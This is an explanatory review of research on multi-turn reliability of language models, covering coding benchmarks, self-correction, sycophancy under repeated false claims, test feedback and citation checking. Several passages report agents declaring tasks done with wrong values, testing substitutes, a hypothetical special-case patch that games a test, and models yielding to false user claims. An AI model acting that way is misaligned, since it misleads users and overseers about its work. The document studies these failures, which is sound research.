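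The four models above showed no sustained recovery, but the other two regained more than half of what they lost. Qwen3 had lost 23 points by turn 3 and regained 17 of them by turn 6, while DS-R1-Distill lost 53 and regained 32. Ma and colleagues' claim that no model showed a sustained recovery is therefore too strong for these two. Part of DS-R1-Distill's drop may come from the testing method rather than from coding failures. If a reply had no marked code block, the testers ran its entire text as a program, and this model's output jumped from 47 to 175 lines at turn 3.

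### Three to ten turns

In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned 792 single requests into three-turn conversations that end with the same goal. They counted a program as a success only if it passed both functional and security tests. Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 51.9% of the single requests. Its success rate in conversation was 30.8% when the user added functionality step by step, 41.7% when the user revised earlier requests, and 47.7% when the user asked it to reorganise the code.

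A control experiment shows that the conversation's length alone doesn't cause the drop in accuracy. On the larger of the two problem sets, o4-mini scored 56.8% on single requests and 58% when two unrelated programming tasks came first, but 38.7% when the earlier turns built up to the final one. It scored 51.8% when the three related requests were in one message, so most of the loss comes from taking the steps one at a time, with the model's own code in between. The step-by-step score may be somewhat too low because the testers joined the code from all three turns before running it, and leftover code from an early version could clash with the final one.

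The researchers then extended 50 of the tasks to as many as ten turns. These are the percentages of programs that were both correct and secure:

| Model | One message | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points. At ten turns, o4-mini succeeded on five fewer tasks than at three, and Gemini and DeepSeek each succeeded on two fewer, which is weak evidence that the extra turns matter much. Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores fell more between one message and three turns than between three turns and ten. This resembles the earlier finding that splitting a prompt into two pieces does nearly as much harm as splitting it into eight.

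### EvoCode-Bench

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of this kind, with newer models and larger projects. It has 13 coding agents work on 26 projects for 5 to 15 rounds each. The agent keeps its files between rounds, and the tests at each round cover the new request and every earlier requirement that still applies. If the agent fails a round, the attempt ends and all remaining rounds count as failures. Each agent gets four attempts at a project, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it.

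On average, the agents passed 46.7% of first rounds, 26.9% of third rounds, 21.3% of fifth rounds and 7.7% of tenth rounds. The two best, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, finished 42.3% and 38.5% of the projects.

The researchers also had each agent solve single rounds starting from a correct reference version of the project. The pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. They infer that the state of the agent's own files causes much of the decline. Agents could also solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference version.

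The rule that ends an attempt at the first failure weakens this inference. An agent that passed 80% of rounds no matter who wrote the earlier code would get through five rounds 33% of the time and ten rounds 11% of the time. The reported scores fall at about that pace, by an average of 18% per round between the first round and the tenth. The scoring would therefore produce a steep decline even if the agents never harmed their own work. The rule may also explain the 57%. If the failed rounds include those that an agent never reached, agents would solve about 57% of them from the reference version simply because they solve about that share of all rounds.

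The researchers' classification of the failures also suggests that accumulated damage wasn't the main cause. At every level of ability, 87% to 90% of failures consisted mainly of unmet requirements. Regressions, where an edit breaks something that worked, were more common among the strongest agents in later rounds, at 18%.

*EvoCode-Bench* adds evidence on revision because the agent has already written code for a requirement before the user changes it. Among the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of those that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. These types of round may differ in difficulty for other reasons, and the benchmark has only 26 projects. Still, the salon owner who drops the deposit after the model has built it is in the same situation, and revision looks harder here than in the studies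 where the model had no old code to undo.

### Errors in the record and errors in the work

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing errors from the transcript to prevent further errors can hurt an agent's performance if the original errors remain in its environment.

Researchers stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue in a weekly schedule, and saved 319 of these situations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each saved point with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end. The models scored 66% when a user message pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a neutral message of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote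 the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself, the score fell from 50% to 44%, because the plan still contained the wrong value.

The rewritten history should have reduced self-conditioning, since the model no longer saw a mistake, but it also removed the only sign that something needed fixing. The exact sizes of the effects depend on the set-up, because the two versions differ in other ways, such as who appears to supply the value, and 71% of the runs reached the 24-step limit.

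Such false records also occurred without the experimenters' intervention. In the original runs, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the plan contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as entered.

### A simple model of breaking and repairing

The results so far mix two rates, how often a turn breaks something and how often a later turn repairs it. A small model helps to separate them. Suppose that a program is either correct or broken. Each turn breaks a correct program with probability e and repairs a broken one with probability r. If b_t is the share of programs broken after t turns, then

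b_{t+1} = b_t × (1 − r) + (1 − b_t) × e

If every program starts out correct, the solution is

b_t = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^t]

If r is above zero, the bracket approaches 1 and the share of broken programs settles at e/(e + r), where turns repair as many programs as they break. If r is zero, the share is 1 − (1 − e)^t, which rises towards 100%. Sinha and colleagues use this case to calculate how long a task a model can finish.

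With e = 0.05, the model gives these shares of broken programs:

| Repair rate r | After 3 turns | After 10 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 13% | 29% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The repair rate makes little difference after three turns but a large one after ten. Two assistants that break programs equally often but repair them at different rates could therefore perform almost the same in a short test and very differently in a long one.

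*EvoCode-Bench* can't provide a value for r because it stops at the first failure. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) comes closer by testing 12 frontier models on 61 software tasks in which the user adds requirements and reports which ones the program still fails to meet. Only 15.4% of the failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions. If each revision had the same chance of success, that chance was about 8%, since 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.154.

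The row for r = 0.08 shows the effect of such a rate, but the rate is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. The failed stages are by definition the ones the models found difficult, and the average covers models that differ widely, the best of which completed 72.1% of the tasks. The repair rate also depends on the feedback the model gets.

The model assumes that e and r are the same for every program and every turn, and that only the current state matters. None of these assumptions is quite true. The breaking rate varies with the request, as the eight-turn study shows. Programs also differ, and the fragile ones break first. Those still intact are sturdier than average, so the measured breaking rate can fall during a conversation even if each program's own rate stays constant.

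Self-conditioning violates the last assumption. After a repair, the program is correct, but the old mistake stays in the transcript and may make another more likely. Suppose the chance of an error, e, doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 after a conversation's first error. If the chance of a repair, r, is 0.5, the long-run share of broken programs rises from 9% to 17%.

Failed repairs may also lower r. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. When the same call failed a second time, this effect grew by a factor of about 28 in probability. If r also dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, the long-run share in the example would reach 33%, almost four times the share under constant rates.

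## What kind of feedback lets a model correct itself?

The rate r in the break-and-repair model is how often a later turn repairs a mistake, and it depends on what the language model reads after making the mistake. Suppose the salon's booking program refuses an appointment that starts at the exact minute the previous one ends. The owner might ask the model to check its work, which gives it no new information. The owner might say that the program is wrong, though owners are sometimes mistaken. Or the model might run the program on that case and read the result.

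### Reviewing an answer with nothing new

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without any outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes made their answers worse.

A little arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and g the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

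p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f

so the review helps only if (1 − p) × f is larger than p × g. A model that starts at 90% and spoils 5% of its right answers has to fix more than 45% of its wrong ones just to come out ahead. The better the model, the harder this gets.

Some early reports of successful self-correction avoided the problem by using the correct answers during the experiment. If the experimenter asks for a second try only when the first answer is wrong, g is zero and accuracy can't fall, but a real user doesn't know which answers are wrong. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues similarly criticised the literature for often overstating self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair evaluations.

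*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed the negative result, arguing that models can correct themselves if the request is neutral and the temperature is zero. The point about wording is sensible, since asking a model to find the mistake implies that there is one. But the evidence for a "universal" ability comes from four models and six datasets, with no error bars, and much of the analysis uses a single dataset.

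*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that the models could recover within the same reply, even without special training in reasoning. So models can detect some errors without feedback. An inserted error may be easier to detect than one of the model's own, though, because it doesn't come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

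### When checking is easier than solving

Stav and colleagues tested five models on tasks that differ in how easily a solver can check an answer. Asking for a review improved results on most of the tasks, with by far the largest gains on SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The solver gets a long list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and has to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one by one.

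At the other extreme was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. A model that doesn't know the answer has little to check it against. The researchers report changes as shares of all questions, which hides how many of its right answers a model gave up. Converted to the rates f and g, their results are:

| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers fixed | Exam: right answers spoiled |
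|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, four of the five models dropped more than half of their right answers when reviewing their work. Their accuracy still rose slightly, from 11% to 13.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, because they had few right answers to lose. Many of those first right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the models seem to have been swapping guesses more than correcting errors.

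The results on the two tasks differ strikingly, but so did the requests. On SAT the model only revised its answer, while on the exam it first had to write a critique. Stav and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because they compare each task only with itself. That is true of the gains on each task, but not of their suggestion that models change fewer right answers to wrong ones on SAT because the answers are easy to check. A model that has to criticise its answer may be more inclined to change it.

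Better evidence comes from comparing types of puzzle within a single reasoning benchmark, BBEH. Two language models rated how easily an answer to each type can be verified. The types rated easier to verify tended to show a larger average gain from self-review (a rank correlation of 0.65).

The Gemini Pro column combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam, both of which reason before they answer. A review improved their scores only slightly, from 97% to 100% on SAT, from 80.9% to 82.3% on BBEH's open questions, and from 34.2% to 35.4% on the exam. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model already corrects itself while reasoning. The main change since 2023 is probably that much of the checking users once had to ask for now happens before the first answer, so a later review finds less.

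More checking can make a model less accurate. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that the accuracy of small models falls as self-correction grows beyond a certain length. In Codenames, a word game where a one-word clue has to lead a partner to the right words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.89.

The experiment has no control to separate the effect of reviewing from that of extra computation. A model might gain as much by solving the problem again without seeing its first answer. For the salon owner, a request to "check this again" is most likely to help when the model can test its answer against the conversation, for example by confirming that a rota gives every stylist a day off, and least likely to help when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

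### Fifty repetitions of the same false claim

A user's objection gives the model new text, but that text may be wrong. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes an extreme case that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied. They wrote 100 false statements, from "A square has five sides" to obscure factual errors, and put each one to seven models 50 times in the same conversation.

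Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the false statement on 4 of 5,000 turns (0.08%), while GPT-3.5 agreed on 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18 of them. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". In a second experiment, with increasingly argumentative messages, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns. But many of its replies were sarcastic, and the people who classified its replies agreed with one another less than they did for any other model.

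All seven models gave in more often on obscure topics, according to University of Arizona News' *Study*, as expected if models are easier to mislead on topics they have less information about. Models in HalluHard's separate experiment similarly guessed about obscure papers and artworks.

Four of the models corrected all of their false answers when shown those answers again in a fresh conversation. This suggests that the models were capable of answering correctly and that the original conversation had made them less reliable. The evidence is limited, however, because the numbers of errors were small and unequal, and some of the errors might have disappeared on any second try.

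### Standing firm is not the same as being right

The user in the Arizona experiment was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score, but it would be useless to a salon owner who had found a real mistake.

*Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023) tested how the two models responded to "Are you sure?" after each of 80 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 never changed an answer, so it kept its 8 wrong answers along with its 72 right ones. ChatGPT changed 66 answers. It abandoned 40 of its 50 right answers and fixed only 14 of its 30 wrong ones, so its score fell from 50 to 24 out of 80.

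Later models fall between the two. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four AI systems on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing exam and challenged every answer three times. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 wrong ones. The counts were 41 and 18 for GPT-4o, 38 and 17 for DeepSeek V3, and 27 and 25 for an assistant called Sider Fusion. Gemini had the worst counts but the highest final accuracy (72.6%). Raw counts exaggerate how easily a stronger system is swayed, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

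A better test gives the model both good and bad advice. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) did this in simulated clinical conversations, where the user suggested an answer after some models had declined to commit to one. Certain models adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at almost the same rate. Such a model responds to being given a suggestion, not to its content, so its apparent corrections are luck. The largest models were the most likely to abandon a justified refusal to answer, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

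In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues also tested the effect of users arguing for right and for wrong answers. Under sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o scored only 27.3% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

### Has this problem gone away?

Queen and Zou's retest seems to contradict the Arizona study. They list the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged among the expired findings, but Marvin Slepian, the Arizona study's senior author, told the university's news service that the study had spanned three years and that "there's still the same unfixed characteristics".

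The two results are compatible, mostly because they concern different models. The newest of the seven models tested in Arizona is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. The retest estimates how strong the effect is in September 2026, so Slepian's remark doesn't describe the models that people use now. The older models also varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever agreed with a false statement, even after 50 repetitions.

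The tests also put different kinds of pressure on the model. In the retest's version of the finding, the user challenges a correct answer the model has given. In the Arizona test, the user made a false statement from the start and kept repeating it. A model could easily keep its correct answer after one "I don't think that's right" and still give in at the thirtieth repetition, and the expired finding gives little evidence about whether that happens. However, few people make the same false claim 50 times in a row.

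An expired effect can still be up to a fifth of its original size, and other forms of deference have lasted longer. Only six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, and the finding that models' praise follows the user's preference had become stronger.

A smaller test with claims about films and novels, reported in Stuff (2026), also found large differences between models. Claude resisted false claims best in that test, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close behind and Gemini and DeepSeek further back.

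The evidence suggests that newer models stick to facts much better when a user merely objects. It doesn't show that they have become better at accepting valid corrections, because neither the Arizona study nor the expired finding tests that.

### How much should an objection count?

The right response to an objection depends on who makes it. Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right, and that the user objects to a share a of wrong answers and a share b of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right after an objection is

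p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × a)

Suppose a model's answer has a probability p = 0.8 of being right. If a careful user, who objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, objects to it, that probability falls to 31%, and the model should reconsider. If the user questions every answer, the probability stays at 80%, because the objection carries no information. In a chat, "that's wrong" looks the same from either user. A reason or a correct value helps because the model can check it. In an experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, for example, agents did better after a message that gave the right value.

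A failed test is closer to an objection with b near zero, because a sound test fails only when something is wrong. Repetition and rudeness don't affect its result.

### One round of repair

Suppose the model writes this Python function to decide whether two of the salon's appointments overlap, with times in minutes after midnight:

```python
def overlaps(start_a, end_a, start_b, end_b):
    return start_a <= end_b and start_b <= end_a
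```

A test then checks two appointments that follow each other directly, one from 9:00 to 9:45 and the other from 9:45 to 10:30:

```python
assert overlaps(540, 585, 585, 630) == False
```

The function returns True, so Python stops and reports an `AssertionError` with the line number of the failed test. The software around the model adds this output to the transcript. From this, the model can identify the failed case and the expected answer, and work out that `<=` treats a shared boundary as an overlap. It replaces both signs with `<` and reruns all the tests in case the change broke something.

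Unlike "are you sure?", the test output shows the model something it didn't know, which is how the program behaves on this input. It also gives the model a reason to stop revising. A model that reviews its work without outside information has no such signal, which is one reason it can replace a good answer.

A feedback loop helps only if the model uses it. In the study by Tack and colleagues, agents could run their programs but seldom did.

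### What failure reports add for coding agents

FeatureLoop, published in October 2026, is the largest recent comparison of the same models with and without outside failure reports. Feng and colleagues had 12 models work on evolving software, using 61 tasks from 34 public projects. Each task has two to eight stages. In one task, the user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then for connecting arrows that follow the shapes when someone drags them, and later for blur effects.

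Each model did every task in three ways. It received the whole specification at the start, or one stage at a time, or one stage at a time with reports of anything that didn't work. To produce these reports, the benchmark runs its hidden tests, and a separate language model describes up to two failures as a user would notice them, for example that an arrow stays in its old position after a drag. The reports contain no code or test names. The model being tested gets at most two attempts per stage to fix the failures before the next request arrives. At the end, the project must meet every requirement and still do everything it could do beforehand.

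These are the results for seven of the models. The last two columns, from the version with reports, show the share of failed stages that the agent repaired and the share of working requirements that later changes did not break.

| Model | All at once (%) | In stages (%) | In stages, with reports (%) | Failed stages repaired (%) | Working requirements kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 12.1 | 100.0 |
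| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 85.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 16.1 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 12.1 | 98.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 | 24.7 | 71.7 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 13.0 | 81.8 |
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 15.4 | 88.6 |

The reports raised the success rate by 12.4 points on average, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 17.1. Grok 4.6 gained 26 points, while GPT-6 Astra gained 3, or two tasks out of 61, partly because it already succeeded often without the reports. The average run with reports used 47% more tokens.

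This is good evidence that agents do better when they get reports from someone else's tests and another attempt after each report. It doesn't separate the effect of the information in the reports from the effect of the extra attempts. An agent might have fixed some faults if the user had only said "check it again". The agents could run code in all three versions, so the comparison also doesn't measure the value of being able to run code.

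Chance also makes some of the individual successes misleading. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without reports and succeeded when reports were enabled, but in 57 of them the benchmark never sent a report during the successful run. It would therefore be wrong to count all 119 as repairs. The net gain is still a fair estimate, because chance can also turn successes into failures.

The first two columns show models doing 11 points better when the work came in stages, which is surprising because they did much worse in the sharded conversations, where the details came one at a time. Each stage in FeatureLoop is a large, working piece of a program and brings a new round of work, while the version with everything at once allows a single session. The benchmark also checks the program before each new request and leaves out whatever already works, so the agent can learn something about the state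 of its code from the request.

### The second attempt rarely helps

Agents were much less likely to fix a failed stage after the second report than after the first. Of 733 stages that failed at first, they fixed 95 (13.0%) after the first report and 18 of the remaining 638 (2.8%) after the second. The chance of repair therefore differs between revisions, whereas the earlier estimate used about 8% for each. GPT-6 Astra, Qwen 3.8 Flash and Hy3 fixed nothing on the second attempt.

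Part of this drop must come from selection, because agents fix the easy faults first, which leaves the harder ones for the second report. It may also matter that each report describes at most two problems, since an agent could fix both and still fail the stage because of an unreported third.

The overall repair rate of 15.4% is also lower than a user should expect for a newly discovered fault, because the benchmark counts failed stages, not separate faults, and a fault that the agent can't fix makes every later stage fail too. The nine tasks in the programming language TypeScript account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those. The repair rate is 26% without these tasks, and 36% for tasks in Go, another programming language.

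Repairing faults and preserving what already works are also separate abilities. Grok 4.6 had the highest repair rate of the 12 models but also lost the most working requirements. GPT-6 Astra repaired about half as many of its failed stages and kept all 57 of the requirements in this count. In the break-and-repair model, Grok has a high r and a high e, while GPT-6 Astra has a low r and a very low e.

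A good report can lead a model to a successful repair. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Flash added a feature to 1Panel, a program for managing servers. The feature depended on a component that existed only after a full server start, so it failed whenever something called it directly. After one report, the model moved the check into the feature itself. The repair held, and the next stage worked on the first attempt.

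Such reports matter because models don't usually repair old damage while doing other work, as the lasting losses in the study by Ma and colleagues suggest.

### Errors that produce no error message

Running a program reveals an error only if the error makes something fail. Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 runs that received reports where needed and still ended in failure, and gave each a main cause:

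| Main cause | Runs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour or wrong interface details | 70 | 26.6 |
| Program doesn't build, start or run properly | 69 | 26.2 |
| New code not connected to what the user uses | 57 | 21.7 |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 | 14.8 |
| Requested case left out | 13 | 4.9 |
| Earlier behaviour broken | 13 | 4.9 |
| Other | 2 | 0.8 |

Only the second cause reliably produces an error message on its own. In the other three quarters of the runs, the program may run without an error and still do the wrong thing, and the agent will find out only if a test checks for that exact problem. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed a task for Socket.IO, a library for live connections between browsers and servers, because its code returned the number of a process instead of the process object. The code was still wrong after two reports, although eight of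 the other eleven models solved the task.

Agents often write their own tests, which can give false reassurance. In 198 of the 263 failed runs (75.3%), the agent either didn't test the feature the way a user would reach it or tested a substitute. One agent wrote and successfully tested a new routine to merge data, but the live service kept using the old one. In the salon example, this would be like fixing and testing the `overlaps` function while the booking form still called an older copy.

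The 75.3% figure shows that a passing test is weak evidence when the agent that wrote the code also chose what to test. It doesn't show that poor testing caused these failures, because the researchers reviewed only failed runs, and agents in successful runs may have skipped the same checks just as often.

Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee a repair. Grok 4.6, working on a chat application called NextChat, fixed the first stage after a report but then introduced an error that stopped the program from running properly. It kept adding features through the remaining four stages without removing the error, and finished with one of six requirements working. In 140 of the 263 failed runs, the model carried a known problem forward in this way.

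A model can also satisfy the test without solving the problem. Suppose that instead of changing `<=` to `<`, the model had added a special case to the salon function:

```python
    if end_a == start_b:
        return False
```

The test would pass. But if the program compares the same two appointments in the opposite order, `end_a` is 10:30 and `start_b` is 9:00, so the special case doesn't apply and the function again reports an overlap. A second test with the order reversed would catch this.

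In FeatureLoop, agents repaired 91 individual requirements within two attempts, but 19 of those repairs (20.9%) left at least one other stated requirement unmet. Some of the unmet requirements had never worked, and later edits had broken others. An agent that stops as soon as the reported symptom disappears would miss all of them.

The benchmark can't measure how often a repair passes the tests but misses the user's purpose, because the failure reports and the final score use the same tests. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by having different people write the tests and the reference solutions, and by having people review every task. For some tasks, they also checked that the tests rejected deliberately faulty programs. A program with a fault that none of the tests covers would still count as a success, and the salon owner would also think it worked until a client ran into the fault.

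## What can check an answer when there is no code to run?

If the salon owner asks whether clients can demand their deposits back, the answer depends on the law, and the model can't check it by running a program. Grounded verification means checking such an answer against something outside the model, like a source document, a database or a measurement. Statutes and blood tests can partly substitute for the test output used to check code, but a person or another model usually has to interpret them.

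### Checking a cited claim

In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the paper that introduced the test. To check this, someone has to find the paper, confirm that its authors, title and year match the citation, read the relevant passage, and compare it with the claim. The citation is correct, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, so the comparison shows that the claim is wrong.

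A check can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, HalluHard's automatic judge checks only claims with a citation, so it misses any false statement without one.

The judge can make mistakes even when checking whether a source exists. It rejected *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real appeals court decision from 2003. It had found the opinion online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers in the citation. A human annotator then found that those numbers were correct.

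Checking a claim against its source requires the full text. SAFE, an older checker that sees only search snippets, rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) because the snippets left out a detail that was in the full review article. Such missing context explains about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. For legal questions, the judge is instructed to record a technical problem rather than a hallucination if a page won't load.

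The comparison takes judgement, and the judge made errors both in accepting claims and in rejecting them. It accepted a model's account of a trademark decision about the name "Fish-Fri", although the opinion doesn't contain the general rule about puns that the model described. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the model's sample questions for teachers aren't in the book, although the advice behind them is.

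HalluHard's judge disagreed with the human annotators on about 12% of content decisions, and that error rate matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 30% of a model's claims are unsupported and that the judge misclassifies 12% of both good and bad claims. The share of rejected claims that are actually fine is

(0.7 × 0.12) / (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88) ≈ 24%

so a model that deleted everything the judge rejected would lose one good claim for every three bad ones. The judge's approval is more dependable, since only about 6% of the claims it accepts would be unsupported.

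### What web search fixes

Fan and colleagues ran two of their models both with and without web search. These are the hallucination rates, in percent of claims for the first three domains and percent of responses for coding:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 |

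Search helped most in research and medicine, where the models had done worst. On research questions, false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

The figures for unsupported content again include nearly all the false references. Subtracting the false references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source and misrepresent it:

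| Research questions (% of claims) | False reference | Real source, unsupported content | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

For GPT-5.2, almost all of the improvement came from citing sources that exist. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% to 49%. But many more claims now cited real sources, so the share of all claims that misrepresented one hardly changed.

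Finding a source is easier than representing it correctly because a search result already contains the title, authors and year, and the model only has to copy them. A paper's findings may appear only on its ninth page, and the model has to reach that page, understand it, and add nothing from memory. According to Fan and colleagues, many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. The judge could open PDFs, so it was often comparing a claim with text that the model had never seen.

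Claude Opus cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this likely accounts for the difference in unsupported content between the two models. An encyclopedia article is easier to summarise correctly because it is short, openly available and written in general terms. Opus's lower rate of unsupported content therefore doesn't show that it read more carefully, and someone who needs the original research might prefer GPT's sources.

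In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's error rate but didn't lower Opus's, which rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With 600 responses, that rise could be chance, but Opus didn't improve in any of the four programming languages. Fan and colleagues don't explain why. They used the default search settings, and Opus may rarely have searched while writing code, though this is a guess. Running the program would have caught many of these errors anyway, because Python stops with an error when a program imports a package that doesn't exist.

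These results are for models that could search while writing. The models never received the judge's verdicts, so HalluHard doesn't measure how well they correct claims that fail a check.

### Legal research tools

Law firms were early customers for tools that combine a language model with a database of real cases. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Some providers advertised that this method eliminated hallucinations.

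Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in *Hallucination‐Free?*, the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, meaning that they fixed their plan before collecting the results. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that, of the two main products, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The article attributes Westlaw's higher hallucination rate partly to its longer answers.

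Answer length could explain much of the gap between the hallucination rates of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI hallucinates in 17% of its answers, an answer twice as long with the same density of errors would contain at least one hallucination 1 − 0.83² ≈ 31% of the time, almost exactly Westlaw's rate. But length alone doesn't explain why Westlaw also gave fewer correct answers, unless a single false statement often made an otherwise correct answer count as incorrect.

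LexisNexis disputed the results. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate, and that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations", with links that let users open and review the source. A working link shows only that the case exists, so lawyers still have to read the opinion to find out whether it supports the answer. On HalluHard's research questions, search left this problem of whether a real source supports the answer largely unsolved for GPT-5.2.

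The rates also describe the products as they were in 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised lawyers in April to read the study with caution, because it appears to have tested older versions. That advice is fair, and it would be wrong to quote 17% or 33% as either product's current error rate. But the study's age is not evidence that the products have improved, and lawyers would need a new test to know how often they err today.

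HalluHard provides newer evidence on general-purpose models, using legal questions taken mostly from the study by Magesh and colleagues. With web search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's legal claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2's failed the check. Search did not lower GPT-5.2's failure rate. Because these figures count claims and the earlier ones count whole answers, comparing them can't show whether a specialised legal database works better than the open web. HalluHard's results do suggest that adding search to a strong model of late 2025 was not enough to make its legal citations safe to use without checking them.

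### Diagnosis as a conversation that narrows

Medical diagnosis also narrows from turn to turn, but each turn can add information that neither the doctor nor the model had before. Most medical AI models process all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), instead has to select its questions.

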